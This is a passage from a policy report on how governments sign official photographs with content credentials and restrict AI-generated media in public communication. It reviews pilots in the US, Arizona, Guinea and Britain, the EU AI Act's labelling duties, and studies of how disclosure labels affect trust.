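In November 2026 LeeYouk tested a much more detailed display. Fifteen people who make social media content each uploaded three posts with AI-made or AI-edited images about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The creators could record which AI techniques they had used and why, attach the source image, and mark the altered areas. Fifteen viewers each assessed nine posts, with access to these records, the creator's history of past disclosures and the result of an automatic detector. Viewers could also blur the AI-made parts.

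Viewers used the records and histories to decide whom to trust, and said they became more aware of partial AI edits. Thinking well of a creator's disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed, and the two judgments should be kept separate. They also doubted that the automatic detector was reliable.

The study was small, and the viewers knew their task was to assess posts. The records were creators' own accounts, which no ministry or anyone else had signed. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether someone scrolling through a feed would notice a mark on an official photograph and open it. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested that. Studies of AI labels are more common, but those labels identify pictures made by AI, not the body that published them.

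Viewers may miss a signature if platforms display it the way they display some AI labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that YouTube and Instagram put certain AI labels only in a post's description, one or two clicks away. Adding detail is not a simple remedy, since WITNESS (2025) warns that people may ignore provenance information when there is too much of it and misread it when there is too little.

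LeeYouk's preliminary interviews show how an honest record can still be incomplete. One participant, who made content for a magazine linked to a South Korean broadcaster, used AI to extend pictures to fit the page but did not disclose it, because the change seemed minor and an AI label might make viewers scroll past. Press officers could easily reason the same way about extending the sky in a flood picture.

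### Genuine footage without a signature

If people come to expect signatures, they may begin to doubt recordings that lack them. Young and colleagues expect this to happen as credentials spread, and give the example of citizens who record human rights abuses without the right equipment. A calculation like the one for the liar's dividend shows how large the effect could be.

As more genuine recordings are signed, an unsigned recording becomes more likely to be fake, even if no fakes are added. Suppose 900 of 1,000 recordings are genuine, 100 are fake, and no fake has a valid signature. If nobody signs, a randomly chosen unsigned recording has a 10% chance of being fake. If half of the genuine recordings are signed, 450 genuine and 100 fake ones remain unsigned, and the chance rises to 18%. If 90% of the genuine recordings are signed, only 90 of them remain unsigned, and the chance is 53%.

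A missing signature is good reason to doubt a recording only if the person who made it would probably have signed it. That is true of pictures from a ministry that signs everything. But a bystander filming a police beating on an old phone had no way to sign the video, so the missing signature is almost no evidence against it. People who hold the bystander to the ministry's standard will reject genuine evidence.

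WITNESS similarly argues that a large share of online material will never have verifiable provenance, because people use open-source AI tools that ignore the rules and a vast number of pictures predate the technology. It fears that courts could dismiss evidence of abuses for lack of cryptographic metadata, and that people could believe one journalist's photograph but not another's because only one had the tools. It therefore wants people to treat provenance as one sign of authenticity among several, alongside fact-checking and forensic analysis.

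C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists the risk that buyers of news and creative work will pay less for material without credentials, which would hurt marginalised communities and small media outlets that lack the tools to add them or can't always use those tools safely.

Some witnesses who could sign their footage have good reason not to, because a signature may help a hostile government identify who filmed its police. WITNESS therefore wants credentials to record how a picture was made, not who made it. In July 2026 it launched a report, described in its *Trustworthy by Design*, with seven scenarios in which provenance systems could expose identities or support surveillance.

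Technical protection of signers' privacy is improving but incomplete. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explains that Google's Pixel 10 uses a method that stops a checker from linking two photographs to the same signer, though the company that issued the certificates can still trace them. Newer signatures, not yet part of the standard, could hide more. But *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) reports that Golaszewski and colleagues found that other clues in manifests, such as software versions and the order of edits, can tie photographs to one device even when each has its own certificate.

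Checking a file can also expose people. McCollum notes that public verification websites receive the whole file, the user's internet address and the time of the check. An investigator examining leaked footage of abuse by officials might not want any outside company to have that information.

In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that he and his colleagues at WITNESS began building tools for verifiable filming about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false. He welcomed Apple's September 2026 announcement that the iPhone 18 Pro can sign a photograph as the camera takes it. If more phones had this feature, more witnesses could answer false accusations of fakery, but officials could also more easily ask why a particular witness had not used it.

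No study seems to have measured how much credibility an unsigned genuine recording loses when signed ones become common. The nearest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who found that faulty provenance information led some people to disbelieve honest pictures, but that finding concerns faulty records rather than missing ones. A ministry that starts signing its pictures can easily reduce the risk by stating, in the same announcement, that the rule applies only to pictures issued in its name and that a missing signature is no reason to reject anyone else's.

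## Governments that have tried signing

Governments have so far signed official pictures only in small trials, and none seems to have published figures on how many people checked a signature or what they concluded. The most ambitious plan, in the United States, depended on a presidential order that lasted less than fifteen months.

### The American federal plan

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, a wide-ranging order on AI, on 30 October 2023. Its section on synthetic media gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to authenticate and label digital content, then another 180 days to write guidance on the available tools. After that, the White House budget office had 180 days to tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate what they publish.

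Within days, according to New America, a senior official announced that the White House would work with C2PA on a system for official content. That December, White House science director Arati Prabhakar told a conference that every citizen should be able to tell whether a government image or video is authentic (Fortune, 2023). A commentary in Tech Policy Press welcomed the promised guidance but argued that technical fixes would fall short without public education.

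NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, released a draft report on synthetic content in April 2024 and the final version that November, according to its *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*. If each step had taken the full time allowed, agencies would have received their instructions around June 2025. But President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the budget office does not appear to have issued the instructions.

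The State Department also led a task force on digital transparency. According to an article on the Nigerian site Newswings, its mission included transparency measures for official government content. It is unclear whether the task force still exists.

### The Pentagon's pilot

Revoking the order did not affect a separate duty that Congress had placed on the Pentagon. Section 1524 of the annual defence act (U.S. Congress, *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C*, 2023) gave the Defense Media Activity, which produces and distributes the Pentagon's public media, a year to start a pilot. The agency had to apply an open provenance standard to official photographs and videos, and consider applying it to historical ones. The law also required a course to teach public affairs staff about provenance.

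On paper, this is the best-designed of the government programmes, because Congress required the Pentagon to measure how well it worked. The Defense Media Activity had to report to the armed services committees by 1 January 2026 and recommend whether to make the pilot permanent. But the law did not require publication, and neither the report nor a collection of signed pictures seems to be public. The pilot ends by law on 1 January 2027.

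Two Senate bills suggest that progress was slow. In June 2024 Senator Gary Peters, who had secured the pilot, introduced *S. 4600* (2024), which would have required briefings on the Pentagon's choice of standard and on any shortage of money or staff. In December 2025, two weeks before the report was due, he and Senator Joni Ernst introduced *S. 3563* (2025), which would have required, by June 2026, a roadmap for "potential future adoption" of provenance technology. Senators would have had little reason to ask for a roadmap if the Pentagon were already signing its pictures routinely.

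The second bill, which Congress did not pass, would only have required the Pentagon to plan for signing. BillTrack50's *US S3563* (2025) lists no step after the Senate referred it to committee on the day it was introduced, so the bill's deadlines have passed.

### Arizona's election office

On 13 January 2025, the opening day of the state legislature, Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, announced a pilot for signing official photographs. His staff photographed the event and signed the pictures with Microsoft's tools. Voters could view the pictures on a "Certified Media" page on the office's website, where Truepic's software displayed their credentials. Truepic's press release, *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025), includes no measure of success.

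Fontes described the credentials as "much like a blue checkmark for photos and videos". The comparison was unfortunate because Twitter had started selling its blue checks two years earlier.

In the press release, the office told voters that valid credentials would assure them its content was authentic. Golaszewski and colleagues seem to have done the only outside test of that promise. They found that a signed image from the pilot passed in January 2025 but failed a year later. The office also warned that it could not add credentials to all its media, so a missing signature would not help a voter decide whether a picture was forged.

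If the office can sign only some of its material, election notices would be a better choice than photographs of a legislature's opening day, which few people would bother to forge. A false notice that a polling place has moved could stop people from voting, and the office sent voters to its website for such information.

### The embassy in Guinea

The US Embassy in Conakry, Guinea, had a more urgent problem. In early 2025, deepfakes of the French ambassador and Guinean politicians were circulating, as was a video falsely claiming that American forces were training Guinean security forces to attack civilians. People had also counterfeited the embassy's own content. The embassy approached Digimarc, a watermarking company, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation with digital watermarks*, an interview with Digimarc's adviser Dom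 Guinard.

Embassy staff used a Digimarc tool to add Content Credentials and an invisible watermark to pictures before posting them, mainly pictures of American diplomats and officials. They needed the watermark because Guineans mostly saw the pictures on Facebook, which strips the credentials.

To check a picture, a person had to download it and upload it to the embassy's checking page. Most Guineans go online by phone, and phone browsers could not run the extensions that check pictures on a computer. Each picture therefore also had a visible prompt to visit the checking page, and the embassy ran a campaign called "Verify Before You Share". Guinard admitted that this was "not the best user experience".

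A forger can copy the visible prompt and put in the address of a fake checking page. People are safer if they learn the real address from the campaign or the embassy's website.

The page was unusual in showing people directly whether a picture came from the embassy. If someone uploaded a picture with valid credentials from another publisher, the page showed that the credentials were valid but that the embassy had not issued the picture, so people would not mistake any valid signature for an official one. But the page could do little about videos such as the deepfake of the French ambassador, which could deceive people without their believing that the American embassy had published it.

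Asked about results, Guinard mentioned "positive comments" on the embassy's social media. The interview includes no figures for how many people used the page or how many of their pictures turned out to be the embassy's, though the embassy or Digimarc could presumably have counted both. No independent account of the tool seems to exist.

### Britain's trial

On 6 October 2026 Government Communications, the British government's communications service, announced that it would test Content Credentials on "some of our digital content" over the following few weeks, without specifying which content. It directs the public, journalists and fact-checkers to Adobe's free Inspect tool, where they can upload a file and see who made it, whether someone edited it or used AI, and whether it came from an official channel.

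The announcement does not name the certificate issuer, tell readers which signer to look for, or link to a signed example. Without these details, a reader who finds only a software company's name in the manifest cannot confirm that the government issued the picture.

Government Communications also told readers they could verify that content "has not been changed in a misleading way". But readers cannot tell from a valid signature whether an edit made before signing was misleading. The service has not explained what readers should conclude when an official picture has no credentials, which will be true of most official pictures during a partial trial.

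Sending citizens to Adobe's tool saves the government from building its own, and a checker outside the government may seem more impartial. But it also lets an American company decide which signatures British citizens see as trusted. The service had apparently published no results by early December 2026.

| Programme | Signer | Material | How people can check | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
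| Pentagon pilot, in law since December 2023 | Defense Media Activity | Official photographs and videos | No public instructions found | None |
| Arizona, January 2025 | Secretary of State's office, with Microsoft tools | Photographs of the legislature's opening day | "Certified Media" page | None from the office; one image failed an outside check a year later |
| US Embassy in Guinea, 2025 | Embassy staff, with a Digimarc tool | Mainly pictures of American officials | Upload to the embassy's own page | "Positive comments" |
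| United Kingdom, October 2026 | Government Communications; issuer not named | "Some" digital content | Upload to Adobe's Inspect tool | None |

### What the trials could have measured

None of these public bodies seems to have published its costs either. The software can be cheap, since the embassy's checking page used free tools from the Content Authenticity Initiative. Staff time probably costs more, because somebody has to sign each picture, look after the key and answer questions when a check fails.

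Counting visits to a checking page would be a start but would understate the benefit. Suppose 50,000 people see a picture and only 100 check it. If one of the 100 is a journalist who exposes a forgery, many of the 50,000 may learn of it from the news. The organisers of Britain's trial name journalists and fact-checkers as users, so they could test a group of them on a mix of genuine and forged government pictures. Half the group could use the signatures and half their usual methods, and the organisers could compare how often each half was right and how long it took.

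A trial should also record what share of official pictures left the press office with a valid signature, because people can draw conclusions from a missing signature only if nearly all official pictures have one.

### What the security agencies advise

Two sets of government guidance from 2025 differ in how strongly they recommend signing. In the first, published in January, the NSA and its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts advise organisations to start signing now, at least for common uses, even though the standard is still changing (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025).

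The agencies' first instruction is to stop losing metadata, so a ministry that wants to sign has to find every step at which its staff, contractors or software strip it from files. The agencies leave open whether the ministry should then sign its whole archive of old pictures or only the published ones. They also suggest ways to show readers that a picture has credentials, such as adding a viewer to the website or pointing people to a browser extension.

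Later that year, the Canadian and British agencies were more cautious in *Public content provenance for organizations* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2025). They warn that provenance may give a poorer return than other ways to build public trust, and that systems bought now could soon be obsolete. They suggest signing only the most critical content. They also note that checking may take longer than the event lasts, which would make a signature on an evacuation order useless to anyone who has to download and upload a file to check it.

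They warn that organisations are unlikely to gain trust if they "self-sign" their provenance records. They compare a good provenance service to a notary, an outsider who confirms who signed a document and when, and suggest using third-party operators or auditors.

The warning matters much more when people suspect a ministry of altering a picture before release than when they only want to know who issued it. An outsider who has seen the original would help with suspicions of alteration, while the ministry's own signature can show who issued the picture once an outsider has confirmed whose key it is.

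### Where the law already requires signatures

No country seems to require its public bodies to sign photographs and videos, but some legislators have imposed similar duties for legal documents. The European Union publishes its laws in the *Official Journal*, whose electronic edition has been the legally authentic one since July 2013. The EU's publications office has to sign that edition. The US Government Publishing Office has signed official PDFs since 2008. About twenty American states have adopted a model law that requires official publishers to authenticate and preserve legal texts they publish only online.

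Other advantages of signed documents over signed pictures have little to do with cryptography. A lawyer who receives a statute as a PDF usually gets the whole file, including the signature, and has a professional reason to check it. If the check fails, the lawyer can download a fresh copy from the official site. A ministry can offer the same fallback for its pictures by keeping a searchable public gallery of originals, which would help even people who have never heard of Content Credentials.

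Japan has taken a different approach with Originator Profile, which newspapers, advertising companies and university researchers developed together. An outside body vets a publisher, and the publisher attaches its verified identity to its web pages so that a browser can display it. The developers aimed it mainly at news and advertising, but it could also help people recognise a false government website. It would help less with a picture shared in a chat app, because the picture is separated from the web page that carries the publisher's identity. There seems to be no published evidence of its effect on readers' judgement.

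### Keeping signatures checkable for decades

National archives need evidence that lasts for generations, far longer than the two years an election office may need a signature to last. The Canadian guide warns that recorded testimony could be difficult to authenticate after more than 25 years, because the certificates behind the identities and time-stamps may not survive. Certificate issuers and hosting companies also close.

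A time-stamp allows a signature to outlast its certificate, but the time-stamp issuer's own certificate also expires. European standards for signed PDFs deal with this by adding new time-stamps. If a ministry signs a picture in 2026 and the time-stamp is good until 2036, the archive obtains a new one before then, covering the picture, the signature, the old time-stamp and the records showing that the certificates were valid. It does the same before 2046. Someone checking in 2051 needs to verify only the newest time-stamp by current methods, and can then rely on the older evidence because it can be shown to have existed while the methods used to create it were still secure.

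If the archive misses a renewal, the chain breaks. Renewal also protects against advances in code-breaking, since a large quantum computer could forge the kinds of signatures commonly used today. In 2024 NIST proposed to stop approving those signatures after 2035, well within the working life of an archive.

Archives also convert files to newer formats so that people can still open them. Conversion breaks the signature because it changes the file, so the archive has to keep the signed original with the converted copy, along with software that can read the original.

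The Canadian guide expects long-term systems to rely on copies and ledgers spread among many organisations, because any single organisation may close. Such systems are at an early stage and can be expensive, according to the guide. A simpler option for a government's own pictures is for a national archive to check each signature when the picture arrives, record the result and protect the file as it does paper records. People would then trust the archive's record instead of checking the signature themselves. That is reasonable if the archive is independent, but much less so if a later government can order it to replace or destroy a file. A signature would expose a replacement, but Content Credentials cannot stop anyone from removing a file from an archive, as the January 2025 guidance acknowledges.

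Signing a scan of an old photograph shows only that the scan has not changed since it was signed. If the original is one of the Soviet pictures from which Stalin's officials erased purged colleagues, the archive could lend its authority to the forgery unless its signed statement describes the retouching.

Archivists have begun taking these needs to C2PA. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026) describes a group from government bodies, libraries, archives and museums that holds regular calls and sends C2PA suggestions on preservation. The Library of Congress announced the group in July 2025, six months after Trump revoked the order, and the group has a contact address there. It does not sign anything for the public, but it is the clearest evidence that civilian federal interest in provenance survived the change of government.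 Murray and Sternfeld list institutions' limited capacity among the main obstacles, along with privacy, legal and ethical problems.

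## Rules against synthetic media in official communication

A rule against synthetic media has to specify which media and channels it covers, whose posts count, which edits staff may still make, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. The most prominent recent rule leaves several of these questions open, at least in public.

### The ban in the EU institutions

On 31 March 2026, Politico reported that the European Commission, Parliament and Council had barred their press teams from using fully AI-generated images and videos in official communication. Staff may still use AI to improve the quality of real footage. According to The Decoder's *EU bars AI-generated content from official communications, according to Politico*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called authenticity a priority in order to "foster citizens' trust". Alfapress' *EU bans use of AI in official communications*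 quotes him saying that the photos and footage the Commission gives journalists "do not include AI-generated content".

The institutions do not appear to have published the rules. heise's *Authenticity offensive* describes them as internal guidelines and mentions strict conditions for improving footage with AI, but does not list the conditions. Reports also differ on which institutions are involved. heise names the Council of Ministers, where national ministers pass laws, while Alfapress names the European Council, where heads of government meet. One secretariat serves both, so the ban may cover both. The Decoder reports that the Parliament's guidelines emphasise "vigilance", which sounds softer than a ban.

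The word "fully" leaves a gap for photographs that AI has changed in one important place, since they are not fully AI-generated but the change does more than improve their quality. The White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears would fall into this gap. EU press officers would surely reject such a picture, but the rule would be better if it clearly required this. Press reports of the ban mention only images and video, so it is unclear whether a press team could use a cloned voice on the radio.

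The ban applies to press teams, but the Parliament has 720 members, most of whom run their own social media accounts. The reports don't mention any compliance checks or penalties. Citizens can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, but they would struggle to show that a press office broke a rule they cannot read. Keeping the rule secret also loses one of the main benefits of abstaining, since people who don't know the rule can't use it to dismiss forged posts.

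### What EU law requires

The EU institutions have set themselves a stricter rule than the law requires. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who makes a deepfake using AI professionally, including a public body, to disclose that the content is AI-made or AI-altered, but it does not forbid deepfakes.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered media that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In guidelines published on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) interprets this broadly, although courts will have the final say. The subject only has to be something that could plausibly exist, so an invented nurse on a health ministry's poster could count. The ministry's intentions do not matter, and it must consider everyone reasonably likely to see the picture, including children,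 elderly people and others who know little about AI. A government would probably fail this test if it defended a realistic picture by saying that its regular followers would recognise it as a meme.

Article 50 requires a disclosure that people can notice without using a tool or clicking on anything, so a manifest recording the use of AI does not satisfy it by itself. A ministry that signs a deepfake also has to label it visibly.

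The code of practice that the European Commission (2026) published on 10 June explains how to label synthetic media. Its main label is an icon with the letters "AI", which may be followed by "generated" or "modified". Signatories put the icon, or an equivalent label, in the picture or in an overlay displayed over it. In a video, they show it at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals. An audio deepfake generally begins with a spoken disclaimer.

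The code is voluntary, but organisations that do not sign it must show in some other way that they comply. The European Commission (2026) lists 192 signatories to the section on labelling, few of them public bodies. The public bodies include the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania and Barcelona's provincial council. The Commission, Parliament and Council are not on the list, though institutions that publish no deepfakes do not need to label any.

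Article 50 has several exemptions that matter to governments:

- **Policing.** Police need not label a deepfake if the law authorises them to use it to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.
- **Satire and art.** Evidently satirical, creative or fictional works need only a less intrusive disclosure.
- **Text.** A public body must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.
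- **Older deepfakes.** Public bodies need not label deepfakes they made before 2 August 2026.

The exemption for text does not extend to realistic images or video. A civil protection agency can send out an AI-written flood warning without a label if an official has properly checked it. The Commission says that a spelling check is not enough, and the agency loses the exemption if AI makes a substantive change after the official signs off. If the agency uses AI to turn the same warning into a realistic video of the minister, it must label the video even if officials have approved it.

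The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page of questions and answers, mentions a transitional period until 2 December 2026 for AI systems already on the market. According to the guidelines, this extra time applied only to companies that had to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. Public bodies had to label their deepfakes from August, though a press office could easily mistake the December date for its own deadline.

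Unlike the institutions' internal ban, Article 50 has outside enforcers. Anyone can complain to the supervising authority, which for EU bodies is the European Data Protection Supervisor. It can fine them up to €750,000. The general maximum is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover for a company if that is higher, but the Act lets each member state decide how far its own public authorities can be fined. In some countries, the only real penalty for a ministry may therefore be damage to its reputation.

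### Rules that depend on realism

The World Health Organization's guidance for staff, *External facing* (2026), lets them use image generators for non-realistic pictures and design elements in reports, presentations and public communication, and tells them to label AI content. It forbids them to "create or alter realistic images or videos of people, places or situations" for internal or external use. The ban on internal use is sensible because a realistic picture made for a training slide could leak with the organisation's logo on it.

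The WHO rule restricts illustrations less than the EU ban does, but photographs more. WHO staff may publish an AI-made cartoon of a mosquito, which the EU ban would forbid if "fully AI-generated images" is read literally. They may not use AI to change a person's expression in a real photograph, or even to sharpen the photograph if "alter" is read literally.

National rules are often less specific about pictures. Britain's policy on generative AI for government communicators tells them not to create misleading content or alter content in a way that removes or replaces its original meaning. This would bar the tearful arrest picture, but it relies on the press office to judge its own work honestly. Canada's guide for federal institutions tells them to identify content produced by generative AI, which is closer to labelled use than to abstention.

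The United Arab Emirates requires the public to get official approval for AI images of national symbols or public figures, according to a warning from its media regulator reported by Ata (2026) in *Using AI to create images of public figures*. The rule might reduce the number of fakes, but it does not commit the government to keeping synthetic media out of its own communication.

| Rule | Realistic AI-made picture | Obvious AI illustration | Real photograph altered by AI |
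|---|---|---|---|
| EU institutions, as reported | No | No, if read literally | Quality improvements only; other changes unclear |
| WHO guidance | No | Yes, with a label | No |
| British policy | Only if it does not mislead | Yes | Only if the original meaning survives |
| Article 50 | Yes, with a visible label | Yes | Yes, with a visible label if the change is significant |

President Trump revoked the order that would have led to labelling instructions for US federal agencies, but an older rule covers part of the problem. Congress regularly forbids agencies to spend money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". In 2004 its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Medicare agency had broken this rule by giving television stations news stories in which a hired narrator posed as a reporter. Viewers could not tell that the government had made the stories. The violation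 was hiding the source, so the rule would probably not cover a false picture that the White House posts under its own name.

Some state and city guidelines address agencies' own use of AI. Under Washington State's 2023 interim guidelines, agencies should label AI-generated content they use in an official capacity. San Francisco's guidelines for city staff forbid AI-generated images, audio or video that could be mistaken for real people, even with disclosure. Many states also restrict deepfakes in election campaigns, but those laws do not generally cover routine government announcements.

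### Where editing becomes generating

A rule that bans any use of AI would be almost impossible to follow. Phone cameras routinely use AI to combine several exposures into one picture, so the rule would exclude most of the photographs that staff take on their phones.

A rule based on how much of a picture AI has made is not much better, because small changes can matter more than large ones. Extending the sky above the minister at the flood barrier might replace a third of the image without misleading anyone, while adding one crack would make the barrier look damaged. It makes more sense to base the rule on what viewers would wrongly conclude from the edited picture.

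The Commission's guidelines mostly take this approach. Under them, removing a passer-by, adjusting the light or reducing noise may be too minor to make a picture a deepfake, depending on the context. They are stricter about journalistic images, where substantial AI editing of the background may affect how authentic the picture seems. But removing a passer-by can matter, for example if the person is a lobbyist whom the minister has denied meeting. The Associated Press's rules are stricter, so the agency could withdraw a ministry's photograph that complies with EU law.

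Improving an image's quality can also add things that were never there. A blurred face lacks the information needed to produce a sharp one, so enlarging software fills in plausible features. In 2020, users of PULSE, a tool from Duke University, gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama and got back the face of a white man. A press office could safely let staff correct brightness, colour and noise, but should forbid tools that invent detail, at least in faces, crowds, text and damage.

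The rule should cover manual editing too. Kensington Palace never said that it used AI on its Mother's Day photograph, and news agencies withdrew the picture without needing to know whether it had. Article 50 applies only to AI, so it does not require a ministry that alters a photograph with ordinary software to disclose the change. Keeping the original and releasing it when someone questions the edit would help with both kinds of alteration.

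### Translated voices, reconstructions and satire

A video that uses AI to translate a minister's speech can convey the words accurately and still show something that never happened. In 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, sent residents automated phone calls in which an AI copy of his voice spoke languages he does not speak, including Mandarin and Yiddish. The calls were genuine official messages, but Adams said people stopped him in the street to tell him they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin. Such calls also get people used to accepting a politician's voice on the phone, which makes it easier to deceive them with fakes like the Biden calls in New Hampshire.

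A ministry can use subtitles or a human interpreter to translate a speech without imitating the speaker's voice. It can also use a synthetic voice that imitates nobody, as long as it discloses in the recording that the voice is synthetic. It should be particularly careful about altering the speaker's lips to match the translation, because viewers then lose an obvious sign that they are hearing a translation.

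Reconstructions raise a different problem because they show things that nobody filmed or that have not happened yet. Suppose the ministry wants to show the town under water to explain why the flood barrier matters. During the next storm, a realistic video could circulate as footage of a real flood, with its caption cropped out. A map or an obviously drawn animation would make the same point. In a similar example from the guidelines, a television presenter stands in front of an animation of retreating glaciers, which the Commission does not consider a deepfake.

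Satire is harder to regulate because people disagree about what is obviously a joke. The guidelines limit the lighter treatment of satire to works that are evidently satirical, judged by their style, where they appear and what the audience expects. If a deepfake both informs and entertains, the duty to inform takes priority and the normal label applies. A government account that mainly publishes news would have a weak case for the lighter treatment, because its audience has little reason to expect satire.

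A ministry might still want to make a deepfake to teach people about deepfakes. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz posted a dancing deepfake of himself on Instagram to warn about the technology, according to heise. An abstention rule could allow such demonstrations if the video makes clear throughout that it is fake, so that a short clip cannot pass for real. This exception would not cover the deepfakes that Viktor Orbán, according to heise, used to attack political opponents while he was Hungary's prime minister.

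### A minister's own account

Leaders could easily avoid a rule that covers only institutional accounts by posting from personal ones. The Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation, counted 36 posts with AI content on President Trump's Truth Social account between his inauguration and the end of March, according to The Decoder. An abstention rule for the White House account alone would have missed them all. Article 50 of the AI Act has a related gap, because the Act does not cover people who use AI in a purely personal capacity. That exemption covers a minister who sends friends an AI-made birthday card, but probably not one who uses the same account to announce a policy.

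American courts have had to distinguish officials' government posts from their personal ones when officials block critics on social media. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an official's post counts as government action only if the official had authority to speak for the government and appeared to be using it. An abstention rule could use much the same test and cover any post, on any account, in which an official announces or defends government business.

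A rule against synthetic media would be difficult to enforce because a press office can discipline a designer but hardly its own minister. An independent body, such as an ombudsman or an audit office, could at least publish a list of breaches and corrections. The rule should require the office to replace an altered picture with the original and explain the change on the same account, because people who saw the false version there are unlikely to look for a correction elsewhere.

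### The case against abstaining

Walter Pasquarelli, who advises the OECD and researches AI-generated content at Cambridge, told Politico that "responsible use beats abstinence". He thinks the EU has missed a chance to show how to use AI transparently in political communication. He has a point, because people learn to recognise labels by seeing them, and a government that requires others to label deepfakes could usefully set an example. But it can teach people with clearly marked demonstrations, on a media literacy page or in schools, without putting realistic synthetic pictures among its news photographs.

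Charities' experience suggests that AI-made images can distract from the message even when labelled, although governments may fare differently. Bond's *Artificial authenticity* summarises a University of East Anglia study of 171 AI-made images from 17 large organisations, which had disclosed the use of AI for 85% of them. Fewer than one in five of the more than 400 public comments were about the cause. In most of the others, people argued about whether the images were real or criticised their quality. People who comment are not typical viewers, and Bond reports no comparison with ordinary photographs, so these findings do not show how much of the distraction came from AI.

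Another objection is that abstaining slows governments down. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a company that sells AI-generated video and so has a commercial interest in the question, told Politico that responding quickly and effectively matters more than ever in a crisis. Renout Van Zandycke, a political communication consultant, warned against letting the risk of deepfakes paralyse communicators.

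Making a video is rarely the slowest part of a crisis response, however. Officials first have to find out what happened and agree on what to say. The Arlington fire department helped end the Pentagon rumour with a few lines of text. In March 2022, when a deepfake showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, he rejected it the same day in a real video of himself, and a synthetic one would have been a poor reply. AI can save more time in drafting and translating text, which an abstention rule for pictures and recordings still allows.

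Cost is a stronger objection, particularly for small public bodies that cannot afford photographers and designers. Fulcrum's *Rethinking GenAI Visuals in Government Communications* notes that image generators produce many versions of a picture much faster than an artist can and take little training to use. But Singapore's finance ministry drew ridicule for its AI-made pictures promoting the 2024 budget, which some internet users compared to creepy scam advertisements. Malaysians mocked similar posters from their government and accused it of cutting corners to avoid paying artists. An official advertisement that resembles a scam is a particular problem because citizens often rely on a message's appearance to recognise impostors.

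Fulcrum recommends strict quality control and using AI to assist illustrators, not replace them. This would address the embarrassment but not necessarily the risk of deception, because a polished fake picture is harder to recognise than a clumsy one. A rule like the WHO's would keep most of the savings, since a small council could still use AI for icons, diagrams and cartoons, and could take photographs on an ordinary phone.

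Accessibility and privacy are the best reasons for exceptions. Synthetic speech helps blind people, and banning it in the name of trust would be perverse. A synthetic picture can also protect someone whom a photograph would endanger, such as a survivor of abuse or war. Bond says many donors prefer authentic pictures even in these cases, but audiences tend to accept illustrations better than images that imitate photographs. A ministry can therefore use a drawing to protect a witness's identity without inventing a realistic face that people might take for the witness's own.

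## What happens when official sources label AI-made material

When a ministry illustrates a flood warning with an AI-made picture and labels it, the ministry is being honest about the picture, as the law may require. But the label may also change how people take the warning, what they think of the ministry, and whether they believe its next, unlabeled picture. Researchers have measured each of these effects, though mostly with news outlets or anonymous social media posts rather than governments.

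### Labels on a health agency's posts

The most direct test is *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a 2025 conference paper by Long, Oyewole and colleagues. They showed 1,500 American adults four posts from the Instagram account of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The posts were mainly visual and covered antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all of them, so any difference between groups came from what the researchers said about AI, not from flaws in AI-made material.

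Participants fell into five groups. One group saw the posts with no mention of AI, and another saw a statement that no AI was involved. Two groups saw a badge, modelled on the Content Credentials design, that read "This message was edited by AI" or "This message was generated by AI". The last group saw no label, but after the fourth post they read that news reports had found that the CDC used generative AI for such messages and decided not to disclose it.

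After each post, participants rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was and answered two questions about its content. At the end, they rated the CDC. All ratings used seven-point scales.

Labels lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points, from about 6.2. Posts labelled "edited" were no more credible than posts labelled "generated", which matters in Europe because the EU's code of practice lets publishers choose between "generated" and "modified". Posts that denied using AI were not measurably more credible than posts that didn't mention it.

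Labels shown with the posts left trust in the CDC almost unchanged, with a difference of 0.01 points. People who learned about the AI afterwards trusted the agency less, by 0.51 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. They also thought it was less transparent than people who saw the labels did. However, labelling did not clearly make the CDC seem more transparent than saying nothing.

Long and colleagues also report that people who saw a label learned 17% less from the posts, but this figure probably overstates the loss. The 17% is a fall in the odds of a correct answer, not in the number of correct answers. On average, participants answered 6.32 of the eight questions correctly, or 79%. A 17% fall in the odds would lower that to about 76%, a loss of roughly a quarter of one question. The badge itself probably did not distract people, because those who saw a similar badge denying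 the use of AI learned as much as those who saw no badge.

Just before rating the agency, the group that learned about the AI afterwards read both that the CDC had used AI and that it had hidden this. The result therefore shows how getting caught by journalists hurts an agency's ratings, but not what happens when a press office notices a missing label and adds it.

The topics were uncontroversial, and the researchers measured reactions only once, in December 2024. Participants also already trusted the CDC, rating its trustworthiness 5.5 out of 7 on average. A government that most people distrust might get less credit for honesty, or it might have less trust to lose.

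Long and colleagues conclude that health bodies would do better to avoid AI in their messages unless benefits such as efficiency or quality make up for the loss of credibility. Their experiment could not measure those benefits because every group saw the same posts.

### When a label costs the publisher trust

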